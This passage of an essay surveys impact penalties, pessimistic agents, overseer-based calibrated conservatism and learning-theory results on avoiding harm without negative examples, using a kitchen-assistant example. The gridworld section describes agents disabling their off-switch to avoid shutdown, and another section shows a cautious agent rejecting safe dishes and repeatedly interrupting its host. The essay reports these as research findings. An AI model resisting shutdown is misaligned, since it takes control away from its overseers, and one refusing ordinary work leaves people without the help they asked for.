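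The agent subtracts a multiple of this penalty from its reward for the task. An agent told to make an omelette can still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. An agent that could save a few steps by walking through a vase walks round it instead.

### Attainable utility, worked out on a vase

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals in addition to the task. For each auxiliary goal *i*, the agent estimates *Qᵢ(s, a)*, the total reward it could collect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible. An action's penalty is how much it changes these totals compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

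Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where *R* is now the reward for the task, *Scale(s)* is the sum of the *Qᵢ(s, ∅)*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues call the method attainable utility preservation.

Suppose a robot starts in the top left square of a grid with two rows and three columns. A vase stands in the top middle square, and the robot's destination is the top right. The robot can get there in two moves by walking through the vase, or in four by going around it along the bottom row. The designer chooses three auxiliary goals without much thought. The first earns a point for every step on which the vase is whole, the second for every step on which it is broken, and the third for every step the robot spends in the bottom left square. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a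 point on every step from now on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the same stream starting one step later is worth 9. The calculation for the robot's first move is as follows.

| Auxiliary goal | Stay put | Step into the vase | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Vase broken | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Robot in bottom left square | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Penalty divided by scale (28) | 0 | 0.425 | 0.068 |

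Smashing the vase loses all 10 points under the first goal. It adds only one point under the second, because the robot could have smashed the vase a step later anyway. The penalty is therefore high even though the two goals reward opposite outcomes. Irreversible actions permanently remove some options, while leaving things alone usually only delays the others.

Now suppose that reaching the destination earns one point and doesn't end the run. After discounting, the route through the vase is worth 0.9 − 0.465λ and the route around it is worth 0.729 − 0.228λ. The robot walks through the vase if λ is below about 0.72, goes around it if λ is between 0.72 and about 3.2, and stays where it is if λ is higher.

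### What the gridworld experiments found

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. In the first, an agent that takes the shortest route pushes a crate into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. In the second, an agent that takes the shortest route runs into a person pacing back and forth. The third tests whether the agent disables its off-switch, the fourth whether it rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back, and the fifth whether it blocks a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary goals were thirty randomly generated reward functions, and the agent's own reward function did not include the side effects.

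An ordinary agent trapped the crate and ran into the person. The full version of attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in all five worlds. When the researchers varied the number of random goals, five were enough. This version avoided the person even though neither its task nor its designers' choice of goals had anything to do with people being hurt. That is about as direct a counterexample to premise (1) as a gridworld can offer. But the agent planned with a perfect model of its world, so it didn't have to learn the effects of running into someone.

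Relative reachability failed the off-switch and conveyor-belt tests in the same study. It penalises only lost options, and an agent that prevents its own shutdown loses none. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, so it heavily penalises an agent for staying on when it would otherwise have been off. A version of this method that learned without a model and looked only one step ahead also failed the off-switch test, because shutdown was more than one step away.

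Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of penalty and baseline in three gridworlds they designed. Relative reachability and attainable utility both performed well in all three with the right baseline. They note that the exact form of relative reachability, which compares every pair of states, is intractable in anything more complex than a gridworld.

### The choice of baseline, and harm through inaction

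All of these penalties, like the measures of harm in the previous section, depend on what the agent compares its action with. The starting state is an obvious candidate. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. An agent that compares the present with the starting state takes the sushi off the belt, because the world would be further from that state if the person ate it.

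Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the conveyor belt collects its reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. This removes the incentive to undo the rescue, but it also removes the incentive to prevent some of the damage that the agent's earlier actions would cause. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops, where wind through the open door will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door and gets no reward for closing it.

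Doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for side effects that the crash would also have caused, such as spilt coffee. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but concede that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues think researchers still have to find safe defaults for continuous control before using impact penalties there.

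The problem is worse when the harm is a failure to help. Under the stepwise baseline, inaction carries no penalty by design. If a guest is choking on a fishbone, the assistant receives no penalty for standing by and may receive one for saving her, because her survival changes what it can achieve. A designer can fix this by making first aid the default, but that requires deciding what the assistant owes a choking guest.

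### Good effects and hidden values

A penalty on all change also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of harmless waste. Strengthening the penalty eventually makes the AI shut the plant down, and weakening it lets the AI release the toxic waste. If the AI found a free way to capture carbon dioxide, the penalty would discourage it from using that too.

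Armstrong and Levinstein reply that people can usually describe the benefit they want far better than the harms they fear, so designers can make an exception for that benefit. Their example is a laser that must deflect an asteroid. A single low-impact AI would not aim it, because saving the Earth is a large impact. So one AI computes the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical, and each acts as if the other were switched off. On that assumption neither answer would change anything, but together they direct the laser at the asteroid. The method works only when someone has thought of the benefit in advance, which nobody had done for the carbon capture.

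Another objection is that the designer's values enter through the description of the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument about an AI whose actions shift the Earth very slightly, which changes the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact means the amount of matter displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. An impact measure gives sensible answers only if it tracks changes that people care about.

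Nobody chose the random goals in Turner and colleagues' experiments for their moral content, but each goal was a function of the gridworld's state, and somebody had already decided that the state would include the vase, the crate and the person. If the state had left out the person, no random goal could have depended on what happened to him. The method needs a description of the world that changes when harm occurs, though the description doesn't have to mark that change as bad.

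Naiff and Goel's more modest defence is that impact should be easier to learn than value. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was momentous, whatever they thought of it. Designers could count an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so, and a measure that counts too many actions as high-impact reduces usefulness more than safety. The defence is plausible, but it still requires somebody to tell the system which differences matter.

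The strength of the penalty is also hard to set. The natural procedure is to start with a very strong penalty and weaken it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and become dangerous at the next one, with no safe and useful range in between.

### An agent that assumes the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that needs neither a list of features nor a default action. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each a program that predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns.

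1. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. It scores each plan by the reward the plan would earn under the least favourable of those models, and picks the plan with the best score.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of its human mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out how much reward the mentor would earn in that world.
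4. If the mentor's reward beats the plan's worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if the best worst-case score is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

The main safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has not yet happened. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. No observation can count against this model relative to the true one while *E* remains unprecedented, because the two have made identical predictions. If β is high enough to keep it in the set, any plan that causes *E* has a worst-case score of zero. The agent will then choose another plan or defer to the mentor. If the model's initial probability is *w*, then

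P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

So if *w* is one in a million, β must be above 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Designers can bring the risk as close to zero as they like by raising β. They don't have to define "bad" or even be able to describe *E*, because the argument is the same whether or not *E* is harmful.

The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models and that a program could check, within the time and memory limits that define the collection of models, whether *E* has occurred. Designers would not normally know *w*, so they could not be sure how high to set β for a harm they hadn't thought of. Cohen and Hutter state that the agent is intractable unless the collection is very simple. They offer the agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate.

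The agent provably earns at least as much reward as its mentor in the limit, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. The proofs give no bound on how long this takes or how often the agent asks for help in the meantime.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid causing *E* if *E* has already happened, whether or not the mentor caused it. Cohen and Hutter suggest choosing a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the catastrophe. They also prove that, under similar assumptions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never does anything the mentor would never do. But if the mentor cuts corners once a year, the agent may cut them more often. In another of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns more. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is.

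### Calibrated conservatism

The most developed recent version of the penalty approach, in Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), adapts attainable utility preservation to language models. It replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be smaller models or any other source of numerical scores. If overseer *i* gives action *a* the score *qᵢ(a)* and a cautious default action *a₀* the score *qᵢ(a₀)*, the penalty is

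Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system picks the action with the highest value of *U(a) − λΔ(a)*, where *U* is the main model's own score. It then observes a loss ℓ, which measures how bad the result was, and adjusts the penalty's strength:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of violations the user will tolerate and η is the size of each adjustment. With both at 0.1, a violation (a loss of 1) raises λ by 0.09 and a step with no loss lowers it by 0.01, so nine such steps cancel one violation. Adjusting λ this way addresses the problem of choosing it in advance. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss can exceed α by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of steps, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that the default action cause no loss and that at least one overseer score every other action differently from the default.

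They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures in which human annotators have labelled ethical violations such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps, were as follows.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0% | 35.0 |
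| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The stricter targets reduced reward, but rewards varied enough between runs that the difference between the last two rows means little. The overseers, however, judged harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, and the default was the action with the fewest violations. Separate model calls counted the violations. The player didn't have to tell harmful options from harmless ones because other parts of the system did.

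Overman and Bayati note that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. In a kitchen with α set at 1%, it would allow an average of one poisoned guest per hundred dinners and become more cautious only after a poisoning.

### Satay for a guest with an allergy

An impact penalty can make up for a system's ignorance of harm, but not for its not knowing what its actions will cause. Suppose an assistant that uses attainable utility preservation is about to serve satay to a guest who has said she is allergic to peanuts. It compares serving the satay with serving nothing. If it knows immunology, it predicts that she will collapse and that it will then be unable to achieve any goal that needs her at the table, such as pouring her tea. The penalty is therefore large, even though the assistant doesn't represent the collapse as bad for her. But if it has learned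 only from successful dinners, it predicts that she will be contented, and the penalty is no larger than for serving satay to anyone else.

The penalty also applies to every meal, because cooking can't be undone. The assistant serves nothing if λ is too high, and it serves the satay even if it predicts the collapse when λ is too low.

The pessimistic assistant can avoid serving peanuts to a guest with a peanut allergy without knowing any immunology. It has seen satay served many times, but never to someone who has mentioned a peanut allergy, so one of its models predicts that doing so will end all reward for ever. If β is high enough, the assistant won't do it unprompted. It may also refuse to serve roast chicken, because the recordings don't show anyone cooking for a guest with an allergy. Since it can't tell which dish is dangerous, it may reject both and ask the host. It would do the same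 for a guest who mentioned that it was her birthday, if no guest had done so before. Early on, it could interrupt the host many times in an evening, and it would never be the first to try a new recipe if its models predicted a possible disaster.

So for unprecedented harms, premise (1) is false of the assistant alone. In theory, it can avoid them with high probability without distinguishing them from harmless novelties. But either the assistant or the host must still be able to choose a safe dish. If the host forgets that satay contains peanuts and orders it, the guest has an allergic reaction, and the theorem gives no protection at later dinners because serving peanuts to an allergic guest now has a precedent.

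## Learning what to avoid from good examples alone

The company that trained its kitchen assistant only on successful dinners assumed that good examples would be enough. According to premise (3) they aren't, because a system comes to represent harm only by modelling cases of harm. Learning theorists have studied a related mathematical question since the 1960s. They ask what a learner can work out about the boundary between valid and invalid things if it sees only valid ones. The answer depends on whether the learner has to find the boundary or only stay on the valid side of it.

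### Finding the boundary

Mark Gold published the basic model in 1967. A language in this model is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner starts with a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and knows that one of them is the true language. An adversary shows it only strings from the true language, one at a time. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat strings, but it must eventually show every string in the language. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the true language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner *identifies* the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

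In the kitchen example, each string is a record of a request and the meal served in response, and the true language contains every record in which nobody is harmed. The recordings of successful dinners are then strings from the language, and a record of a harmful meal is an invalid string.

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model with numbers in place of strings. Candidate language 1 is the multiples of 1, candidate language 2 is the multiples of 2, and so on. Suppose the true language is the even numbers. A system that produces only multiples of 4 produces nothing invalid, even though it never produces 2 or 6. A system that produces the multiples of 3 produces some invalid numbers, because 3 and 9 are odd.

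A learner can identify the true language here by always guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen so far. If the stream begins 12, 8, 20, 2, it guesses the multiples of 12, of 8, of 8 again and then of 2, after which its guess never changes. Having settled on the even numbers, the learner can reject bad examples such as 9, even though it has seen only good ones. Karbasi and colleagues cite this collection of languages as one where their impossibility result applies, which appears to be a slip.

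Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which collections allow this. Each candidate needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings that don't all appear in any stricter candidate, meaning one that lies wholly inside the first. Once the adversary has shown the tell-tale, the learner can guess that candidate, because the correct one can't be stricter. For example, the tell-tale for the multiples of *i* is the single number *i*.

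Few interesting collections meet Angluin's condition. Gold had already shown that identification fails for the regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognise. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an easier example. Its candidates are all the arithmetic progressions of whole numbers, whether they start somewhere and go up for ever or run for ever in both directions.

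The adversary shows −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up". The learner has to guess this eventually, because it may be the true language. The adversary then shows −2 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −2 up". If the adversary carries on with −3, −4 and so on, it shows every whole number, so the true language is the whole number line, and the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

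The problem comes entirely from candidate rules that are too permissive. The rule "every meal is harmless" fits any number of recordings of successful dinners, and no further success will ever contradict it. A learner can guard against this by preferring stricter rules, but if the permissive rule is true, there may be infinitely many stricter ones that fit everything the learner has seen so far.

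### Detecting somebody else's mistakes

Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a learner in this position could at least detect whether another system produces invalid output. They focus on hallucinations, the fluent but false statements language models make, but their mathematics covers invalid output of any kind. Their detector receives the stream of valid strings and can check whether the other system can produce a given string. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether that system ever produces anything invalid.

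They prove that a detector exists for a collection exactly when a learner can identify its languages. Getting a detector from a learner is the easy direction, because once the learner has identified the language, it can check more and more strings for one that the system can produce but the language excludes.

Conversely, a working detector would make identification possible. The learner could run it on each candidate language as if that candidate were a system's output. The stream of examples eventually rules out every candidate that lacks a valid string, and the detector eventually flags every candidate that contains an invalid one. The first candidate on the list that survives both tests is the true language. Because identification is usually impossible, detection is too.

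Suppose the stream now runs through every possible string, valid and invalid, each with a correct label. Karbasi and colleagues prove that these labelled negative examples make detection possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The proof is simple. The detector checks whether the system can produce any string that the stream has labelled invalid. Any invalid string the system can produce will eventually appear in the stream, so the detector will find the fault.

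A detector of that kind does not generalise. In the kitchen, it would flag serving satay to a guest with a peanut allergy only after receiving a label for that exact meal. A better learner could use the same labels to guess the first candidate on its list that agrees with all of them. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually contradicts a label, so the guess becomes correct and then covers meals that nobody has labelled yet.

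Karbasi and colleagues see the theorem as support for training language models on human feedback. The theorem is suggestive at most, because it assumes that every possible string gets a label, and human raters label only a tiny share of what a model could write.

### Producing valid strings without finding the boundary

A kitchen assistant only has to serve meals that hurt nobody, which is a much easier problem than judging every conceivable meal. Kleinberg and Mullainathan keep Gold's model but change the task. After each example, the learner must produce a string that the adversary hasn't shown. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid.

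With the arithmetic progressions, two examples are enough for the learner to produce valid numbers for ever. If it has seen 3 and 7, the true progression must also contain 11, 15, 19 and so on, whatever its step. The two examples don't determine whether 5 or −1 is valid, and the learner may never identify the true progression.

Other collections don't have such an obvious safe core, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can succeed for every countable collection.

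1. At step *t*, the learner considers the first *t* candidates and throws out any that lack a string the adversary has shown.
2. It calls a surviving candidate *critical* if it lies inside every surviving candidate that comes before it on the list. The critical candidates are therefore nested, each inside the one before.
3. It produces an unseen string from the innermost critical candidate.

To see why this works, suppose the true language is number *z* on the list. Examples will eventually rule out every earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of it. From then on, the true language lies inside all the earlier candidates that remain, so it is critical. Once the learner is also considering at least the first *z* candidates, the innermost critical one is either the true language or something inside it. Every string in it is therefore valid, though the learner never gets confirmation that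 it has reached this point.

The method handles candidates that permit too much by always moving to a narrower one, which reduces the variety of its output. The narrowest candidate may keep shrinking, so an assistant that worked this way might end up suggesting only endless variations on one dish, such as chicken and rice.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that no method can avoid this limitation in general. A learner can eventually produce all the unseen valid strings and no invalid ones exactly when it can identify the language. If the learner may miss any finite number of valid strings, it can succeed on somewhat more collections of languages, but still not on the regular languages, which are far simpler than any human language.

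### What this does to the premises

As a general claim about learning, premise (3) is false. A learner that has seen only even numbers can come to reject 9 without seeing any examples of invalid numbers.

This learner was given a list of candidates, each a proposal about which numbers to exclude. A defender of the premise could argue that the list counts as modelling harm, since modelling harm can include what a designer supplies, but that seems too generous. A list of possible menus contains nothing about what is wrong with the dishes each one leaves out. An assistant that settled on the right menu could refuse satay to the right guests and still have no category for being hurt. It would be tracking a perfect stand-in for harm, which premise (2) forbids.

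Premise (1) is weaker. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner eventually stops producing invalid strings for good, even in collections where Karbasi and colleagues have shown that nobody could build a detector for them. A system can therefore avoid harm reliably without sorting all the options into harmful and harmless, as long as it has a supply of options that are in fact harmless. An assistant like this can give a host a safe dinner, but it can't offer the full range of safe dinners unless it finds the boundary between safe and unsafe ones.

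### When the good examples are not all good

So far every example has been good, but a kitchen recording may end in applause even though the guest fell ill the next morning. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies this kind of overlap between a valid language *K*, such as the meals that guests enjoy, and a harmful language *H*, the meals that hurt someone. The adversary goes through every string in both languages and labels each one as a member of *K* or of *H*, so a string that belongs to both eventually appears with each label. The learner has to produce only strings that are in *K* but not in *H*.

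Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that harmful examples don't make identification possible, even though negative examples solved the detection problem. In their construction, *K* is the set of all integers. *H* contains zero, the positive even numbers and the negative integers down to some limit that the learner doesn't know. The safe numbers are the positive odd numbers and everything below the limit.

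The adversary shows one whole number after another as valid, and mixes in even numbers labelled harmful. The simplest explanation is that no negative number is harmful. If the learner never guesses this, the adversary makes it true, and the learner is always wrong. If the learner does guess it, the adversary labels −1 harmful and waits for the learner to guess that −1 is the only harmful negative number. Then it labels −2 harmful, and so on. A learner that makes each of these guesses will see every negative number labelled harmful. Only the positive odd numbers are then safe, but the learner has guessed otherwise infinitely often.

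The labels don't help because the "valid" ones are provisional. In Karbasi and colleagues' setting, a "valid" label is final. Here it means only that nobody has called the string harmful yet, so the learner never gets a confirmed example of a safe string.

It can be impossible even to produce safe strings without identifying the safe language. Anastasopoulos and colleagues require the learner to produce new safe strings if there are infinitely many, and to give a special signal if there are finitely many or none. In a simplified version of their argument, all positive whole numbers are valid. The harmful numbers are either all of them, or the even numbers plus every number from 1 to some unknown *n*. The adversary starts with a small *n* and waits for the learner to produce a safe number, as it must if that *n* is correct. Then the adversary raises *n* and waits again. If this goes on forever,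 every number is harmful, and the learner has kept producing numbers when it should have given the signal.

This argument depends on the signal, because the learner's difficulty is knowing when to stop. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also claim that safe generation is as hard as identification when the learner may produce anything once nothing safe remains. Their proof uses a safe generator only to check whether one candidate lies inside another. That isn't enough for identification, because we can already check this for arithmetic progressions, and identifying them is still impossible. Their work therefore doesn't settle this more lenient version.

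Anastasopoulos and colleagues do find cases where a learner can succeed. One is where every pairing of a possible valid language *K* with a possible harmful language *H* leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner then assumes the smallest *K* and the largest *H* that the evidence allows, and produces strings that are in *K* but not in *H*. Another is where only finitely many valid strings are harmful. The adversary eventually has to reveal all of them, and any new valid string after that is safe. A third is where the learner can identify both languages and check whether a given pair leaves any safe strings. They draw the practical lesson that a very broad definition of harm can itself make the task impossible.

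None of this contradicts Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem. Their method requires every example to belong to the true language. If the target is the safe part of *K*, a single delicious but poisonous meal in the stream makes the learner reject the correct candidate. If the stream contains no harmful strings, this can't happen, and the theorem applies to the safe language as to any other. The learner can therefore do without harmful examples, but only if somebody who can recognise them has removed them all.

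### How far the model carries over

Real training data doesn't come from an adversary that picks the most misleading order. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) replaces the adversary with random samples from an unknown distribution that gives every valid string some chance of appearing. Even then, for a large class of learners, including those that predict the next token, it remains impossible in most collections to produce the full range of valid strings and nothing else. Negative examples again make this possible for every countable collection.

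The basic model also leaves out prompts. A kitchen assistant has to answer a request, so it can't serve just any dish. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to learners that must complete a prompt, provided that every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of it. But when there are finitely many candidates, they can say in advance how many examples the learner will need only if there are no prompts.

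Suppose there are two candidates. Both contain every string beginning with *a*, but one also contains the odd-length strings beginning with *b*, and the other contains the even-length ones. An adversary can show the learner a million strings beginning with *a* and then ask for one beginning with *b*. The examples are all good, but they fit both candidates, so the learner can only guess whether the length should be odd or even.

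The kitchen assistant is even worse off. The theorem assumes that every valid string eventually appears, but the assistant's recordings include no dinner at which a cook worked around an allergy. A guarantee based on that assumption doesn't cover the guest with the peanut allergy, no matter how many more recordings of the same kind the company adds.

Success in the limit also has no deadline, so a learner could make a million mistakes first and still count as successful. In *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026) therefore count the mistakes. Their learner starts by giving each of *N* candidates a weight of 1. At each step, it produces the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the greatest total weight. When the next valid string arrives, the learner sets the weight of every candidate that lacks that string to zero. It doubles the weight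 of every candidate that contains the new string but lacks the string the learner just produced.

Nobody tells the learner that it made a mistake, but each real mistake doubles the weight of the true language. The total weight never rises, because the string the learner produced had at least as much weight behind it as the string that arrived. After *m* mistakes the true language therefore has a weight of 2^*m*, which can't exceed *N*, so

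m ≤ log₂ N

With a thousand candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that no method can guarantee fewer based only on the number of candidates.

A limit of nine mistakes is low for a spelling assistant but high for a cook, because any of the nine could be a poisoned guest rather than an oversalted soup. The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. If two candidates share exactly a million strings, the adversary can show all of those first, and the learner can get through them without error and then make its one mistake immediately afterwards.

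### What a careful cook gives away

The strings in Gold's model come from a source with no purposes. The learner can't conclude anything from a string's absence so far, because it may still appear later. But if a cook has a jar of peanuts within reach, knows that guests love satay and never makes it for one particular guest, the omission suggests that she has a reason. Researchers in value learning use this kind of evidence to infer what people want from what they do.

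Recent work connects the two fields. Kleinberg and colleagues obtain their bound by translating language generation into a setting that Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2025, in which a learner sees correct demonstrations but no scores. The candidates in that setting are reward functions, which score each outcome by how good it is. Kleinberg and colleagues also apply their method to this setting, which gives the first bounds on mistakes for a learner with an infinite list of possible reward functions.

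How much a careful demonstrator reveals depends on how much trouble she takes. Suppose a cook can scrub a pan before using it, at a cost of 1 unit of effort. A common assumption in value learning is that people choose an option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. If residue in the pan doesn't matter to her, she scrubs with probability

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.27

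If leaving the residue would cost her 3 units, she scrubs with probability

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.88

One scrubbed pan therefore favours the hypothesis that residue matters by a little over three to one, and five in a row favour it by more than 350 to one. But the assistant can't tell from the scrubbing why residue matters. The cook might be protecting someone with an allergy or might dislike the taste of old garlic.

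*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed that an assistant may not need to see the cook at work. In its example, a robot enters a room where a person has been living for some time, and an unbroken vase stands on the most direct route across the room. If the person hadn't cared about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now. The paper's algorithm considers the pasts that could have led to the room's present state and infers which preferences would make that state likely. In a gridworld, a robot that used this algorithm and was told only to reach a door walked round the vase.

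The inference works only where carelessness would have left a trace. Shah and colleagues included a second room where the vase stood well away from the person's path. It would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing from its survival. Similarly, even careful cooks provide no evidence about peanuts if their kitchen has never fed a guest with an allergy.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2020) describes a learner that infers prohibitions directly. The learner is given the demonstrators' goal and searches for the restrictions that best explain why they didn't pursue it in the easiest way. A shortcut that nobody takes is probably off limits. The method needs a list of possible restrictions, much as Gold's learner needs a list of candidates, and it can't find a restriction that its designers'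 description of the world leaves out.

These methods weaken premise (3) more than Gold's model does, because the learner finds out that someone works to prevent a certain outcome, which is closer to a concept of harm than a boundary between strings is. To make sense of a cook scrubbing a pan, the assistant has to represent the outcome she is preventing. Whether that counts as having modelled harm depends on how strictly one reads the term.

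### Harm that happens only on paper

To get negative examples without injuring guests, a designer can also make them up. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) did this in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*. Their system learns a model of its environment and uses it to generate stretches of behaviour for a person to rate. These include behaviours it predicts the person will like, behaviours it predicts they will dislike, behaviours whose rating is uncertain, and behaviours unlike any it has shown before. The system learns a reward function from the ratings before it acts.

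Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the same approach in a three-dimensional world where the agent had to collect objects. Human contractors supplied all the data, and the agent learned its model of the world from recordings of them behaving safely. The agent then behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary trial and error. Both experiments used agents far simpler than current language models, but they show that a learner can train on harmful cases that never happened.

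An assistant built this way could describe serving satay to the guest with the allergy and ask the host to rate the idea. The host would object, and nobody would need to have an allergic reaction. But the assistant has to think of the question, and it is unlikely to imagine a dinner with an allergic guest if the recordings never mention allergies. If it does ask, the host's answer counts as instruction about harm, so premise (3) holds in this case.

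Developers of language models put negative examples to use through the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The ordinary loss for a piece of text to which the model gives probability *p* is −log *p*, which falls as the text becomes more likely. Training on good text does push down the probability of everything else, because probabilities add up to one, but it pushes down unseen good text along with the bad. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a loss for text the model should avoid:

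−log(1 − p)

If the model gives the unwanted text a probability of 0.5, this loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, it is only 0.01. They used it mainly to stop models from repeating themselves, but the same formula applies to any unwanted text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It makes the answer people preferred more likely relative to the one they rejected.

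In Gold's terms, the rejected answers count against a candidate that allows too much, which no number of good examples can do. A model can learn from them that one answer was worse than another, but not whether it was worse because it was dull or because it would have put someone in hospital.

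## Understanding suffering one has never felt or named

Rejecting a model's answer shows it only that something was wrong, but a person can also explain what. Suppose the host tells the kitchen assistant that satay would put the guest in terrible pain, and that pain is bad for her. Some philosophers would say that an assistant that has never felt pain can't fully understand this. If they are right, premise (3) is too weak, because the assistant couldn't represent harm without having been hurt itself, however many cases were described to it.

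### Feeling pain for the first time

The best-known argument of this kind draws on a thought experiment that Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something, and Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* separates the claim that Mary learns something from the claim that she couldn't have deduced it from what she already knew.

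Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* retells the Mary story with pain. This Mary knows all the physiology of pain but has congenital insensitivity to it, so she cannot feel bodily pain of any kind. She invents a cure, takes it, and burns her hand.

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, asks what such a person learns about value. In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone who has never felt pain can know everything about it that isn't evaluative, including what it does to nerves and behaviour, and what people want.
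2. When she first feels pain, she learns why it is bad and why she shouldn't inflict it on others.
3. She couldn't have worked this out from what she knew before.
4. If reasons came only from what people already want, she could have worked it out.
5. So some reasons don't come from what people already want.

Kahane argues against internalism about practical reason, the view that someone has a reason to do something only if it serves what she wants, or would want after thinking clearly with all the relevant information. An internalist can reject step 4 by saying that nobody has all the relevant information about pain until she has felt it. That might rescue internalism, but the internalist would be conceding step 3, which is the step that is a problem for a software assistant.

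Kahane also suggests that the case might refute physicalism, the view that all facts are physical. Mørch spells out this argument and notes that one obvious way to escape it is to deny that there are any facts about what is bad. David Chalmers had argued that we can deny moral facts in this way but not our own experiences, which force themselves on us. Kahane replies that the badness of pain "seems to force itself upon us just like phenomenal properties", which are the ways experiences feel.

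### An old fact grasped in a new way

Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something but deny that she learns a new fact. Brian Loar and David Papineau hold that she gains a new concept for a fact she already knew. On Papineau's account, thinking about pain with the new concept activates a copy of pain, which reading a textbook description does not. David Lewis held that she gains only abilities, such as imagining pain and recognising it when it returns. If the same reasoning applies to Kahane's case, the newcomer already knew that pain is bad, because everyone had told her so, and the burn lets her grasp that fact differently.

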